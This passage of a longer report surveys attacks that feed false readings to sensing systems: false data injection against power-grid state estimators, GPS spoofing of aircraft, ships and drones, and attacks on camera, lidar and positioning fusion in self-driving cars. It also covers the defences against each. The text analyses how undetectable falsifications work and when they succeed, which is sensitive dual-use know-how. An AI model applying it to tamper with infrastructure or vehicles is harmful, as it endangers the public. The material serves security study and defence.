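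Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold*, give a physical explanation of why false readings can pass the residual test on grids with a meter on every line. The angle differences around any closed loop of lines must sum to zero, because the loop ends at the bus where it started. Li and colleagues prove that in the DC model the residual test checks only these loop sums. False flows therefore pass if the angle differences they imply still sum to zero around every loop. If a line belongs to no loop, its reading can't be checked against the other flow readings.

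### How many meters the attacker needs

Liu and colleagues simulated the attack on five standard test grids from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Their attacker knows H and can change some readings before they reach the estimator. The fourth column below gives the fewest meters with which they found an undetectable falsification. The last column gives m − n + 1, the number that is enough whichever meters the attacker controls. It is enough because it leaves only n − 1 readings outside the attacker's control, too few to determine n unknowns.

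| Test grid | Unknown angles | Readings | Smallest number found | Always enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-bus | 8 | 27 | 4 | 20 |
| 14-bus | 13 | 54 | 4 | 42 |
| 30-bus | 29 | 112 | 4 | 84 |
| 118-bus | 117 | 490 | 4 | 374 |
| 300-bus | 299 | 1,122 | 4 | 824 |

Four meters are enough even in the largest grid because each bus connects to only a few others, so a change in one angle affects only the meters near it. The 300-bus grid has almost four readings for every unknown, but this redundancy doesn't expose the attack because the 1,118 meters that the attacker leaves alone would give the same readings whether the angle had its true value or the false one.

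These are the weakest points in each grid, and an attacker who cannot choose the meters does worse. With a random 30% of the meters, the simulated attacker found an undetectable falsification about 60% of the time in the 300-bus grid and about 10% of the time in the 118-bus grid. An attacker free to choose the meters needed ten or fewer to put a chosen error into a single angle without changing any other, for at least half of the angles in every grid. When Liu and colleagues instead limited the attacker to a random set of 700 meters in the 300-bus grid, the attacker could falsify only 13 to 16 angles in this way.

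### Objections about knowledge, access and spare capacity

The attacker in these simulations has a great deal of inside information, as Liu, Ning and Reiter stress in the longer journal version of *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2011). They point out that a grid's configuration changes often, through daily maintenance and unexpected outages, and that normally only the control centre has the current version. Many of the meters are in guarded substations. Experienced operators might also notice that something is wrong, even if the residual looks normal.

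The DC model is another weakness because it leaves out the nonlinear relationship between voltages and power, which the more accurate AC model includes. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (El Mrabet and Ranganathan, 2026) reports that an attacker who plans with the DC model is more likely to trigger the alarm of an AC estimator. To avoid that, the attacker would need the operators' own current estimate of the grid's state, which is hard to obtain. The paper also mentions studies of attacks that need little or no knowledge of the grid's layout. Even after detecting an attack, operators may not have enough trustworthy readings left to estimate part of the grid.

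Li and colleagues conclude that under the AC model it is almost impossible to reconstruct the grid's loops from readings alone, but feasible for an attacker who also has the layout. This is a good reason to keep the layout secret. The result is only partly reassuring, however, because it concerns an attacker who wants to know every undetectable falsification, and one is enough to do harm.

Islam, Serpedin and Takiddin (2026), in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, object that attack studies can overstate the threat because they often assume the attacker has detailed knowledge of the grid or access to the detector. An attacker who controls only some sensors must also make the false readings fit the true ones from the rest. Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, reviewed 50 studies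 of attacks on machine-learning systems in industry and found that researchers also test defences under simplified threat models. They add that an attack on a controller has to be judged with the controller running, because each false reading changes what the machinery does next.

Even a successful falsification may not damage anything. Grid operators normally plan for the loss of any single line or generator, a rule known as N-1 reliability. Their software simulates each possible loss and chooses the cheapest generation plan that avoids overloads in all of them. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, tested attacks against this procedure on a synthetic 2,000-bus model of the Texas grid. At peak demand the busiest branch carried about 77% of its limit. According to the attacker's calculations, an attack designed by an earlier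 method should have overloaded that branch, but the actual flow didn't change. The results were similar for the five busiest branches.

Chu and colleagues then gave the attacker complete knowledge of the planning software. The attacks still caused an overload only after a component failed, so the attacker would have to cause that failure physically as well as falsify a large share of the meters. This is the most substantial objection, though it comes from one synthetic grid and concerns only overloaded lines, not, for instance, false data that distort electricity prices. Spare capacity protected the grid even though nobody had detected the false readings.

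Guarding substations protects readings less than it seems to, because an attacker need not visit a meter if its readings travel over an insecure network. *Real-world case studies for a process-aware IDS* describes communication links between field stations and control centres that do not authenticate messages. An intruder on such a link could alter individual readings or replay a whole set of old ones. The number of meters in the IEEE simulations is therefore a poor guide to the attacker's effort, since if forty meters report through one unprotected link, an intruder can falsify all forty readings by breaking into that link.

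### False readings in real attacks

Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known attack that showed operators false normal readings. It sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant by driving them outside their normal range while replaying recordings of normal operation to the monitoring system.

More recent intruders have also hidden dangerous conditions from operators. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and other agencies, 2026) describes a campaign against American water, energy and local government facilities. Programmable logic controllers are small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves, and the intruders reached ones that owners had left exposed to the internet. They changed the controllers'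 programs, manipulated the data on operators' screens and disabled alarm and shutdown logic, so that systems could become unsafe without warning. Some victims suffered disruption and financial loss.

The advisory, last updated in July 2026, does not describe anyone calculating a falsification of the form Hc. The intruders had a simpler option, because the controllers they had broken into ran both the machinery and the alarms. The hackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 did not need to deceive a state estimator either, since they could open circuit breakers remotely. These incidents are good evidence that attackers can get access to industrial systems and falsify what operators see, but much weaker evidence that anyone has carried out the precise, grid-wide attack that Liu and colleagues analysed.

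### When the true state is still recoverable

Redundancy helps against an attacker who controls only some of the sensors. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many false sensors a system can tolerate. They consider a linear system with p sensors that a computer reads repeatedly. The attacker controls a fixed set of up to q sensors and can make them report any values. The defender knows how the system behaves over time but not which sensors are false. The other sensors have no noise.

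The defender can always recover the true state from an attacker who controls up to q sensors if any two different states would give different readings on more than 2q sensors at some point. If states A and B differ on only 2q sensors, the attacker can falsify q of them so that half match state A and half match state B. The defender then cannot determine which half is false.

There are only p sensors, so 2q must be less than p, which means fewer than half of the sensors can be false (one out of three, one out of four or two out of five). A majority vote among identical sensors has the same limit. Fawzi and colleagues add that almost all linear systems reach this limit even if every sensor measures something different, given as many rounds of readings as unknowns. This is possible because each part of a system usually influences the others over time, so a sensor in one place eventually registers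 what happened elsewhere.

"Almost all" here means that a system with randomly chosen coefficients would have zero chance of being an exception. Engineers don't choose coefficients at random, and a single snapshot of a power grid falls far short of the limit. Recovery from q false meters is guaranteed only if every two different states differ on more than 2q readings. In the 300-bus test grid, two states can differ on just four, so a snapshot guarantees recovery from at most one false meter, although the general limit for 1,122 sensors would be 560.

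Finding the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the data can also take impractically long. Fawzi and colleagues therefore propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the errors instead of the number of false sensors, though it sometimes tolerates fewer false sensors. With three meters measuring one quantity, it picks the middle reading, which is 10 for the first row of the earlier table but 15 for the second.

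Fawzi and colleagues count an attack on a sensor's communication link as an attack on the sensor, so q includes every reading the attacker controls, however they got control. If one source feeds all p sensors, a single intrusion makes q equal to p. Adding sensors to the same source raises p and q equally, so it cannot bring q below the bound of half of p. The web agent in the first section is in this position because its three channels all derive from one page's markup.

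Partial sharing can be just as damaging. A system with nine sensors can tolerate at most four false ones, so an intruder on a link that carries five of them can falsify too many. If the nine are spread evenly over three links, the same intruder controls only three, and the other six can be enough to recover the state. The largest shared source should therefore carry fewer than half of the readings.

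### Protected meters

A control centre can also make some of its meters much harder to falsify, for example by guarding them physically and authenticating their messages. In the three-meter example, one protected meter is enough to expose the attack. It keeps reading 10, so the attacker can raise only the other two to 15, which leaves a residual. The operators also know to trust the protected meter's reading.

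For a whole grid, the protected meters must be able to determine all n angles by themselves. Any change c in the angles would then require a false value from at least one protected meter, which the attacker cannot supply. Rakesh Bobba and colleagues showed in 2010 that protecting such a set is both necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks in the DC model. Protecting fewer than n meters is never enough, because it leaves at least m − n + 1 meters that the attacker can falsify. The minimum is 299 of the 1,122 meters (27%) in the 300-bus grid and 117 of the 490 (24%) in the 118-bus grid.

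That is a lot of equipment to secure, and the choice of meters matters as well as the number. If several protected meters cover the same few buses, some angles elsewhere remain open to attack. *Protection Placement for State Estimation Measurement Data Integrity* (2018) is one of several studies of where to put the protection. A utility that cannot afford to protect the full set can start with the weakest points, so that an attacker needs many more than four meters.

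An easier defense is to look for signs of forgery in the readings themselves. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) concerns false readings that come from a neural network and lack the normal noise of real meters. Such readings resemble the suspiciously unanimous witnesses in the first section. Checking for missing noise can work when the attacker invents the readings, but adding a fixed amount to genuine readings leaves their noise intact.

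### A secret signal and its echo

Replayed recordings, like those Stuxnet used, have normal noise and are consistent with one another because they are real measurements from an earlier time. In 2009 Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a way to detect them, which engineers now call physical watermarking. The controller adds small, secret random changes to its commands. If it opens a valve slightly more than necessary, the flow meter should show slightly more flow a moment later. A recording from yesterday shows the effects of yesterday's random changes, which won't match today's.

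If the controller nudges a valve up or down at random once a minute, and the meter is accurate enough to show the direction, an old recording has a one-in-two chance of matching each nudge. Its chance of matching 20 in a row is about one in a million. Real meters are noisy, so detection takes longer or needs larger nudges. Larger nudges make the plant run less efficiently, even when nobody is attacking it.

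Unlike a comparison between channels, watermarking can expose a replay even if the attacker has replaced every reading in the plant, because the readings must echo a signal that the controller supplies. However, an attacker who can read the commands and has a good model of the plant could calculate the expected echo and include it. Adding a constant amount to live readings leaves the echo intact, so watermarking is no substitute for protected meters. *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) develops a related defence that varies the system's behaviour in ways the attacker cannot predict, so that any model the attacker has built goes out of date.

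### Newer meters with a common clock

Grid operators have also been adding another type of meter, the phasor measurement unit, which measures voltage angles much more directly. El Mrabet and Ranganathan count more than 2,500 of them in North America, each producing 30 to 60 measurements a second. Researchers have proposed using them to check the older meters, and they do take readings by a separate method.

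These units need precisely synchronised clocks to compare angles at distant places, though, and they take their time from GPS satellites. El Mrabet and Ranganathan describe experiments in which researchers fed a false GPS signal to a unit's time receiver. A timing error of microseconds pushed the measured angle outside the industry standard's limits. Guarding the unit and authenticating its messages would not have prevented this, because the error entered through the antenna.

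## Satellite navigation and the instruments that inherit its errors, 2001 to 2026

By 2001, power grids and telephone networks were already taking their time from the Global Positioning System (GPS). The US government had planned to make GPS the country's only basis for radio navigation by 2010, and a presidential commission asked for a study of the risks first. The Volpe Center wrote that study, *Vulnerability Assessment of the Transportation Infrastructure Relying on the Global Positioning System* (2001), for the Department of Transportation. It rejected an earlier Johns Hopkins University finding that GPS and its correction systems could be an aircraft's only means of navigation, partly because a counterfeit signal could give aircraft false positions. It concluded that independent backups were essential in some cases.

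The report also described a cross-check that a false GPS signal would defeat. On American waterways, reference stations at known positions measure the error in GPS and broadcast corrections to ships, and a monitor at the same site checks those corrections. If someone spoofs the station by sending it a false signal that it accepts as real, the monitor receives the same signal and can't detect the attack. The Volpe Center knew of no spoofing device at the time, and of no practical defence against one.

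### How a receiver finds a faulty satellite

Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own orbit. The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get a distance. Its own clock is slightly wrong, though, which adds the same error to every distance. For satellite i, the measured range is:

Rᵢ = dᵢ + cδ

Here dᵢ is the true distance, c is the speed of light and δ is the receiver's clock error. The receiver needs four satellites to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and δ.

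A receiver can usually see more than the four satellites it needs to calculate its position. It uses the extra ones for receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), a version of the residual test that control centres apply to their meters. If one satellite's clock is wrong by a microsecond, its range is wrong by 300 metres, and no single position fits all the ranges. *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024), published by OPSGROUP, a membership group for people who work in international flight operations, explains that the receiver then recalculates the position with each satellite left out in turn. When it leaves out the faulty one, the remaining ranges fit. The receiver needs five satellites to detect a disagreement and six to identify which satellite is causing it. Searching for several faulty satellites at once takes far more computation, so traditional RAIM looks for only one.

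A spoofer who imitates every satellite can make all the ranges fit a false position by giving each signal the delay that a receiver at that position would measure. The receiver then computes the same position whichever signal it leaves out. RAIM, which OPSGROUP says "was never designed to protect against spoofing", can still detect a spoofer who imitates one or two satellites while the receiver tracks many real ones. But satellite signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown out all of them.

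### A drone and a yacht

Todd Humphreys and his colleagues built a spoofer for research and described the threat in GPS World. As far as they knew, every stand-alone civilian receiver then on sale was "trivial to spoof". In 2012 Humphreys's team at the University of Texas at Austin tested spoofing on a small helicopter drone at White Sands, New Mexico. False signals indicated that the hovering drone was rising, so its autopilot made it descend, and a safety pilot had to take over.

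The following year the team tested the attack on a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. The false signals reached both of the ship's GPS antennas without setting off an alarm. The displayed position drifted from the planned course, and the crew steered to correct it, which took the ship off course. The electronic chart showed a straight line while the wake curved behind the ship. The owners cooperated in both tests, and the spoofer was on board the yacht, so the tests showed that the attack was possible but not how easily a stranger could carry it out.

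### Receivers a known distance apart

More receivers can help if something compares their positions. *On the Requirements for Successful GPS Spoofing Attacks* (Tippenhauer, Pöpper and colleagues, 2011) works out what an attacker must do to deceive several receivers at once.

A cargo ship might have one receiver at the bow and another 200 metres away at the stern. If an attacker transmits the false signals for all the satellites from a single antenna, they travel the same path to the bow and gain the same extra delay. In the equation above, adding the same amount to every range changes the clock error δ but not the position. The same is true at the stern, so both receivers report the same false position, with clocks that differ by less than a microsecond. Because the crew knows that the receivers are 200 metres apart, the matching positions reveal the attack.

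The attacker needs several antennas, each in a suitable place, to keep the spacing right. The table shows where the antenna imitating one satellite can stand once the attacker has chosen the false positions and the orbit to broadcast.

| Receivers in a known formation | Possible places for the antenna |
|---|---|
| 1 | Anywhere |
| 2 | On one curved surface |
| 3 | On one curve |
| 4 | At most two points |
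| 5 or more | One point |

With civilian signals, the attacker can also invent the orbits, which allows other surfaces, curves and points. A receiver could remove much of that freedom by rejecting orbits that don't match the published ones. With five receivers, the one remaining point would then be roughly as far away as the real satellite, about 20,000 kilometres up.

Each extra receiver restricts a spoofer by adding a place where radio waves have to arrive at the right moment, which the attacker can arrange only by moving an antenna. Extra satellites don't restrict the spoofer in this way because they only add more delays to calculate.

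The geometry is less strict in practice because ordinary position errors of a few metres force the defender to allow some tolerance, which the attacker can use. Jansen, Tippenhauer and Pöpper (2016), in *Multi-receiver GPS Spoofing Detection*, built the check and found that the receivers could be closer together than earlier work had suggested. This is because neighbouring receivers share much of their error, and shared errors cancel when the distance between the receivers is calculated. The analysis also assumes that every false signal reaches every receiver. An attacker who could get close to each receiver, or aim a narrow beam at it, could deceive each one separately. Tippenhauer and colleagues suggest moving one receiver so that the attacker doesn't know its position.

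### Airliners since 2023

In September 2023, crews flying over northern Iraq began reporting false positions and wrong clocks. OPSGROUP received about 20 reports in that first wave. By January 2024, satellite navigation spoofing affected about 300 flights a day, and by August about 1,500. Analysts using the positions that aircraft broadcast counted 41,000 spoofed flights in the month to 15 August 2024, though these broadcasts don't reveal every case.

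Nearly all the signals came from military units trying to confuse drones, ships or guided weapons. OPSGROUP found no evidence that anyone was targeting civil aircraft, and *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), published by the air traffic control providers' association CANSO, reaches the same conclusion. The false positions were therefore crude. Aircraft near Cyprus mostly appeared to be at Beirut airport, and those over the western Black Sea at Simferopol in Crimea. A crew can see a jump like that on the map. An attacker targeting a particular aircraft could start from its true position and shift the false one slowly, as on the yacht, so the airlines' experience is weak evidence of how well their checks would work against a careful attack.

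Later counts measure different things. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, gives the rate at which aircraft lost GPS altogether. That rate doubled from 28.1 events per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024, and was provisionally 57.1 in 2025. Jamming, which blocks the signal without replacing it, accounts for much of this. In incident reports to the same association, spoofing rose 193% from 2023 to 2025, while jamming rose 67% (Creamer Media, 2026). Spoofing started from a low base because the wave began only in the last four months of 2023.

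*GNSS RFI* (Murphy, 2026) reports Boeing's data, recorded on 886 of its 777s and 787s during 305,510 flights between June 2024 and May 2025. About 30% of the flights had GPS trouble, and 77% did in the airspace around Ankara. Of the affected flights, 72% lost the signal, 19% had position errors and 9% had a wrong date or time. About one in 18 of all flights therefore had position errors. These are long-range aircraft, often on routes between Europe and Asia that pass near war zones, so the rate for all airliners is probably lower. Crew reports give much smaller numbers. India's government told parliament of 1,951 cases in the two years to November 2025, according to GPS World, although there was daily spoofing near Delhi and Lahore for part of that time.

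### What the satellite receiver feeds

Many systems on a modern airliner use the receiver's position and time. The table draws on lists from Murphy, IATA and OPSGROUP, and the details vary between aircraft.

| System | What it takes | What false data can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Flight management system, which guides the aircraft along its route | Position | A wrong position, or loss of satellite navigation |
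| Hybrid inertial system | Position | A wrong backup position |
| Terrain warning system | Position and altitude | False "pull up" calls, or silence near real terrain |
| ADS-B transponder, which broadcasts the aircraft's position | Position | A false position on controllers' screens |
| Aircraft clock | Time and date | Missing or invalid text messages to and from controllers |

Some of these systems compare the satellite data with data from other sensors. Murphy notes that designers intended these comparisons for signal failures, and that nobody has measured how well they work against spoofing. Other systems check very little, and many functions use the time and date without checking them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warns that an aircraft may be unable to identify a false signal or let the crew deselect it.

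IATA advises crews who suspect interference to check their position with air traffic control. A radar position is independent, but if the controller has only the ADS-B broadcast, the position on the screen came from the aircraft's own satellite receiver, and comparing it with the crew's position repeats the mistake of Aeroperú 603. The Volpe Center anticipated this gap in 2001. American plans kept radar as a backup for ADS-B, but there is no radar over oceans and some remote areas.

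### Inertial systems and terrain warnings

An inertial system tracks an aircraft's movement from a known starting point by measuring acceleration and rotation. It receives no radio signal, which makes it a natural backup for satellite navigation. Its position error typically grows by about a nautical mile an hour, so manufacturers introduced hybrid systems that use the satellite position to correct the drift. If the satellite position is false, a hybrid can treat the difference between the two positions as inertial drift and shift a good inertial position towards the false one.

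The first reports from Baghdad included apparent failures of the inertial system, and some crews had to ask controllers for headings. The crew of one Embraer business jet flying to Dubai reported losing both GPS receivers, the GPS in both of their tablet computers and the inertial system. TechSpot's *Aircraft GPS spoofing problem grows as aviation industry fails to agree* quotes OPSGROUP calling this "unthinkable" and a "fundamental flaw in avionics design".

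It is unclear from pilots' reports whether the inertial units themselves went wrong or only the computers that combine their output with GPS. The effect of spoofing also depends on the aircraft's design. OPSGROUP reproduces a display from an Airbus A320 over Iraq on which the flight management system's position was still correct although the GPS position was false. Crews can sometimes make the inertial backup independent of GPS again. The group's guidance tells them to deselect the hybrid mode, if the aircraft has one, and accept the drift. Even a purely inertial system needs a correct starting position. At Beirut, where spoofing reaches aircraft on the ground, crews had trouble aligning their inertial systems before departure.

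False data can also remain in a receiver after the false signal ends. A receiver stores each satellite's orbit and replaces it when newer data arrive. If a spoofer has supplied an orbit with a future time stamp, the receiver may treat the real data as out of date and keep the false orbit. The receiver appears to work normally while the only satellites overhead are ones the spoofer did not imitate. Hours later the imitated satellites rise, and the receiver combines their genuine signals with the false orbits. RAIM can discard the first of these satellites, but eventually they outnumber the satellites with correct orbits.

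OPSGROUP presents this as a plausible worst case and offers one flight as possible evidence. United Airlines Flight 83 from Delhi to Newark encountered spoofing early in its journey on 1 August 2024, and its recorded track jumped and reset for the rest of the flight. An inertial system on its own would have drifted smoothly. The pattern fits a contaminated receiver, though a track alone can't prove it. The remedy is to wipe the receiver's memory completely, since a normal restart may keep the old orbit data.

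The 950 participants in OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) worried most about terrain warnings. Like the system on Aeroperú 603, a modern terrain warning system uses a radio altimeter, but it also looks ahead by comparing the aircraft's GPS position with a stored terrain map. After spoofing, it can order the crew to climb when the aircraft is over flat ground or at cruising altitude, and it may not work properly even after GPS returns. According to OPSGROUP's crew guidance, taking GPS out of the flight management system doesn't help, because the terrain system has its own connection to the receiver.

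A crew that obeys a false warning may climb into other traffic. Crews who learn to ignore the warnings may ignore a real one, and the participants feared that this would undo decades of progress in preventing crashes into terrain.

### Authenticated signals

Cryptography can show that navigation data came from a real satellite. Europe's Galileo system has offered this to civilian users since July 2025 under the name Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). A satellite sends its orbit and clock data, then a short code calculated from those data with a secret key, and later the key. The receiver checks that the key belongs to Galileo and uses it to check the code. A forger can't produce the code until the key is public, and by then the receiver no longer accepts codes made with it.

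Authenticating satellite data with a key released later depends on the receiver having a separate source of time, accurate to about half a minute in normal use. Without one, an attacker could wait for the key, forge the data and send everything late. A receiver that sets its clock only from the satellites would be using the suspect signal to check itself.

OSNMA would protect the stored orbits of Galileo satellites from the contamination described above. It does much less to protect the ranges, which depend on when a signal arrives and not on what it contains. An attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them late, a technique that the Volpe Center called meaconing, and every code will still be valid. Tippenhauer and colleagues analysed the same attack on encrypted military signals, where the attacker can delay a signal but can't send it early. If P is the receiver's true position,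 L′ the false one, Sᵢ the position of satellite i and δ′ the clock error that the receiver ends up with, then for every satellite:

|P − Sᵢ| ≤ |L′ − Sᵢ| + cδ′

No false range can be shorter than the true distance. To make a receiver appear one kilometre closer to a satellite, an attacker must therefore make the receiver's time at least 3.3 microseconds late. A very stable onboard clock could reveal this error, but an ordinary quartz clock can drift that much on its own within minutes. Authentication narrows the attacker's choices, but the receiver needs an independent clock to make use of that limit.

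Airliners will not benefit soon. Murphy expects the first certification standard for aircraft receivers that use two frequencies and several satellite systems to arrive in early 2027, and lists OSNMA as part of the continuing work. OPSGROUP thinks using several satellite systems without authentication gives only brief protection, because spoofers can change their settings to imitate the additional systems too. Cost has also slowed progress, and Wesson, Shepard and Humphreys called any such defence "a tough sell" in *Straight Talk on Anti-Spoofing*.

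### Antennas and other navigation aids

Real satellites are spread across the sky, but a single spoofer's signals all come from one direction. An antenna with several elements can measure a signal's direction because the signal reaches some elements slightly before others. Separate receivers on a ship use the same principle, but this antenna is small enough for an aircraft. The Volpe Center quoted an expert who thought this was probably the best defence, but found that nobody was selling it. A related military antenna, which blocks reception from the direction of a jammer, cost about $15,000.

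Twenty-five years later, according to Murphy, the standards bodies are just beginning joint work on such antennas for civil aircraft. A major problem is guaranteeing the accuracy of the position while the antenna changes what it receives. Blocking one direction also blocks any real satellites there, which reduces the surplus of satellites that RAIM needs.

With distance measuring equipment (DME), an aircraft sends a pulse to a ground station and times the reply to measure its distance. Distances to two stations can give a position, and a false satellite signal doesn't change them. Murphy counts ground-based radio aids as independent of the satellites but also as possible targets, since someone could imitate a ground station too. An attacker would then have to deceive both systems in a consistent way. Boeing's list of possible additions includes eLoran, a ground-based system with powerful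 low-frequency signals.

OPSGROUP's participants called for a sufficient network of the older aids to remain in service. Using these aids can still depend on the satellite receiver, because the flight management system usually chooses which ground stations to tune based on its own estimate of position. AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* lists automatic tuning among the functions that interference can disrupt. If a false satellite position leads the system to place an aircraft over Cyprus in Beirut, it may look for stations that are out of range or badly placed, even though usable ones are nearby. The crew can tune the stations by hand, but they first need to know roughly where the aircraft is.

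## Cameras, lidar and fused positioning in self-driving cars, 2020 to 2026

Self-driving cars also use satellite positions, but most designs combine them with sensors that work in different ways. A camera records colour and texture but does not measure distance directly. Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses, producing a cloud of points that outlines the shapes around the car. Radar works in darkness and fog but gives a coarser picture. Engineers combine readings from several sensors into one estimate, a method called sensor fusion, mainly because each sensor is strong where another is weak.

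Many security researchers also came to see fusion as a defence. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tests the argument that, as long as an attacker can't deceive every sensor at once, some method of fusion can use the remaining sensor to detect or overrule the false reading. Physics supports this argument. A sticker on a road sign changes the camera image but not the sign's shape, so the lidar reading stays almost the same. A laser aimed at the lidar can add false points, but nobody had shown that it could fool the camera's object detector too. An attacker who uses a separate method for each sensor has to carry out both and synchronise them, so the sensors provide forced diversity in Littlewood and Miller's sense.

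Belief in fusion as a defence spread faster than the evidence for it. In *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' perception systems. Only six of the studies attacked fusion itself. Sixteen proposed it as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack in question.

### Merging two detections

In late fusion, one neural network looks for objects in the camera image and another looks for them in the lidar points. The system projects each lidar box onto the image and compares it with the camera's boxes:

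overlap = area that both boxes cover / area that either box covers

If the overlap exceeds a threshold, the system treats the two boxes as one object. Early fusion combines the data before detection, for example by attaching to each lidar point the image features at the same spot. A single network then detects objects in the combined data.

A late-fusion system also needs a rule for objects that only one sensor reports. If the car brakes for anything either sensor reports, an attacker has to deceive both sensors to hide a real object but only one to invent a false one. If the car brakes only when both sensors agree, the attacker has to deceive only one to hide an object but both to invent one. If an attacker can deceive each sensor one time in ten, independently, the first rule cuts the chance of hiding an object from 10% to 1% but raises the chance of inventing one from 10% to 19%. Under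 the second rule, the chance of hiding an object is 19% and the chance of inventing one is 1%.

### A traffic cone that both sensors missed

Cao and colleagues looked for a single object that would defeat both the camera and the lidar. An object's shape determines where the lidar points fall and also affects its outline and shading in the camera image. The shape is therefore upstream of both channels, and changing it alters both readings without synchronisation.

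The team tested slightly reshaped traffic cones, benches and toy cars on perception models from two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI. In the recorded and miniature scenes, an attack succeeded only if the camera network and the lidar network both missed the object. In those cases, no rule for merging the two networks' outputs could have recovered the object.

| Test | Ordinary object | Reshaped object |
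|---|---|---|
| Objects added to 100 recorded street scenes | Detected in every scene | Both networks missed it in 91–100% of scenes |
| Full-size cube, with lidar on a real vehicle | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Detected in 1 of 108 frames |
| Small cone on a miniature road, with camera and lidar | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Both networks missed it at 18 of 20 positions |
| Apollo driving towards a cone in a simulator | No collisions in 100 runs | 100 collisions in 100 runs |

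Random changes of a similar size hid the cone from both networks in only 8% of scenes. Fusion therefore gave good protection against accidental damage and careless attackers. Cao and colleagues succeeded because they knew both networks in full and could search for the rare shapes that neither detects.

The camera and the lidar both recorded the shape accurately, but two different networks then misread it. Some of Knight and Leveson's programs had similarly failed together because of unrelated mistakes.

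The defences the team tried helped only partly. Smoothing the sensor data reduced the attack's success with the cone from 100% to 66% without making ordinary cones harder to detect. The attack with the bench still succeeded 69% of the time after the team retrained a camera network on altered objects. Cao and colleagues also suggest adding radar, or more cameras and lidars at different angles. This would make an attack harder, although each sensor would still measure the same shape.

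### How a filter weighs three sources of position

A self-driving car needs to know its own position to within centimetres in order to stay in its lane. Most designs use a Kalman filter, which alternates between two steps. It first predicts the car's position from inertial measurements. It then corrects the prediction whenever a new position arrives, either from the satellite receiver or from software that matches the lidar scan to a stored map. In one dimension, the correction is:

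new estimate = x + K(z − x), with K = P/(P + R)

Here x is the predicted position and z the measured one. P and R are the variances of their errors, so K is close to 1 when the prediction is much less certain than the measurement. Before applying the correction, the filter usually runs a version of the residual test and rejects the measurement as an outlier if:

(z − x)²/(P + R) > 3.841

Normal errors exceed this limit about one time in twenty. Both formulas contain P, so a less certain prediction makes the filter accept larger gaps and also move further towards the measurement. Suppose satellite positions have a typical error of 10 cm. If the prediction's typical error is 5 cm, the filter accepts a gap of up to 22 cm and moves a fifth of the way towards the measurement. If the prediction's typical error is 20 cm, those figures rise to 44 cm and four-fifths. The largest shift that one false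 position can cause therefore rises from about 4 cm to 35 cm.

### When the false satellite position prevailed

In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested Baidu Apollo's positioning filter, which normally locates a car to within about 5 cm. They fed it recorded sensor data with falsified satellite positions. The attack they modeled assumes that someone drives behind the car with a spoofer and tracks the car's true position.

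Fusion usually worked because the lidar supplied five positions for every one from the satellites, and these pulled the estimate back. On Apollo's own recorded drive, the team searched for the most damaging false positions in each ten-second window. In 76% of the windows, even these shifted the estimate by less than the 0.9 metres needed to take a car off a local road. On an artificial drive without sensor noise, the largest shift was under 8 cm.

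In 14% of the windows, however, the shift exceeded two metres. Large shifts mostly occurred when the filter's own estimate and the lidar's position were both unusually uncertain, so the filter gave more weight to the false satellite position. As the estimate moved away from the truth, the filter began rejecting the correct lidar positions as outliers. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. It needed only one false channel, whereas on the A320 it took two frozen vanes to outvote the working one.

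The team then designed an attack that waits for these weak moments. They tried it on six recorded drives, with up to two minutes for each attempt and the best settings for each drive. It moved the estimate far enough to send the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts, and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. Choosing the settings from other drives reduced the average success rates to 84.2% and 80.7%.

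Comparing the attack with one that used random false positions shows most clearly how much harder fusion made the attacker's task. Shen and colleagues ran both attacks on Apollo's filter and two general robotics filters, all using Apollo's recorded drive.

| Filter | Normal position error | Off the road with random false positions | Off the road with the designed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | About 5 cm | 3.7% | 98% |
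| First robotics filter | Up to 1.9 m | 97.4% | 100% |
| Second robotics filter | Up to 1.2 m | 95.9% | 100% |

All three filters fuse several sources, but only Apollo's resisted the random attack. Its protection depended on its other inputs being accurate enough to correct a false one. To defeat Apollo's filter, an attacker had to follow the car and wait for a suitable moment, which is much harder than broadcasting false positions at random.

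### A shared source or a bad weighting

The cone and the false satellite positions defeated fusion for different reasons, so they need different repairs. In the positioning attack, the lidar data came from a separate source and was usually correct. It could have exposed the attack if the filter's weighting and outlier rules had not suppressed it, so better rules could have helped. With the cone, neither network detected an obstacle, so a better rule for merging their outputs would not have helped.

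Shen and colleagues suggest checking the position against a camera that detects lane markings. If the filter places the car in the middle of its lane while the camera shows it crossing a line, at least one of them is wrong. At the time, Apollo used lane detection only to calibrate its cameras, and Autoware didn't use it at all. Such a check has to allow for worn markings and deliberate lane changes. It also doesn't give the car its correct position, and a car that responds by stopping in a motorway lane is still in danger.

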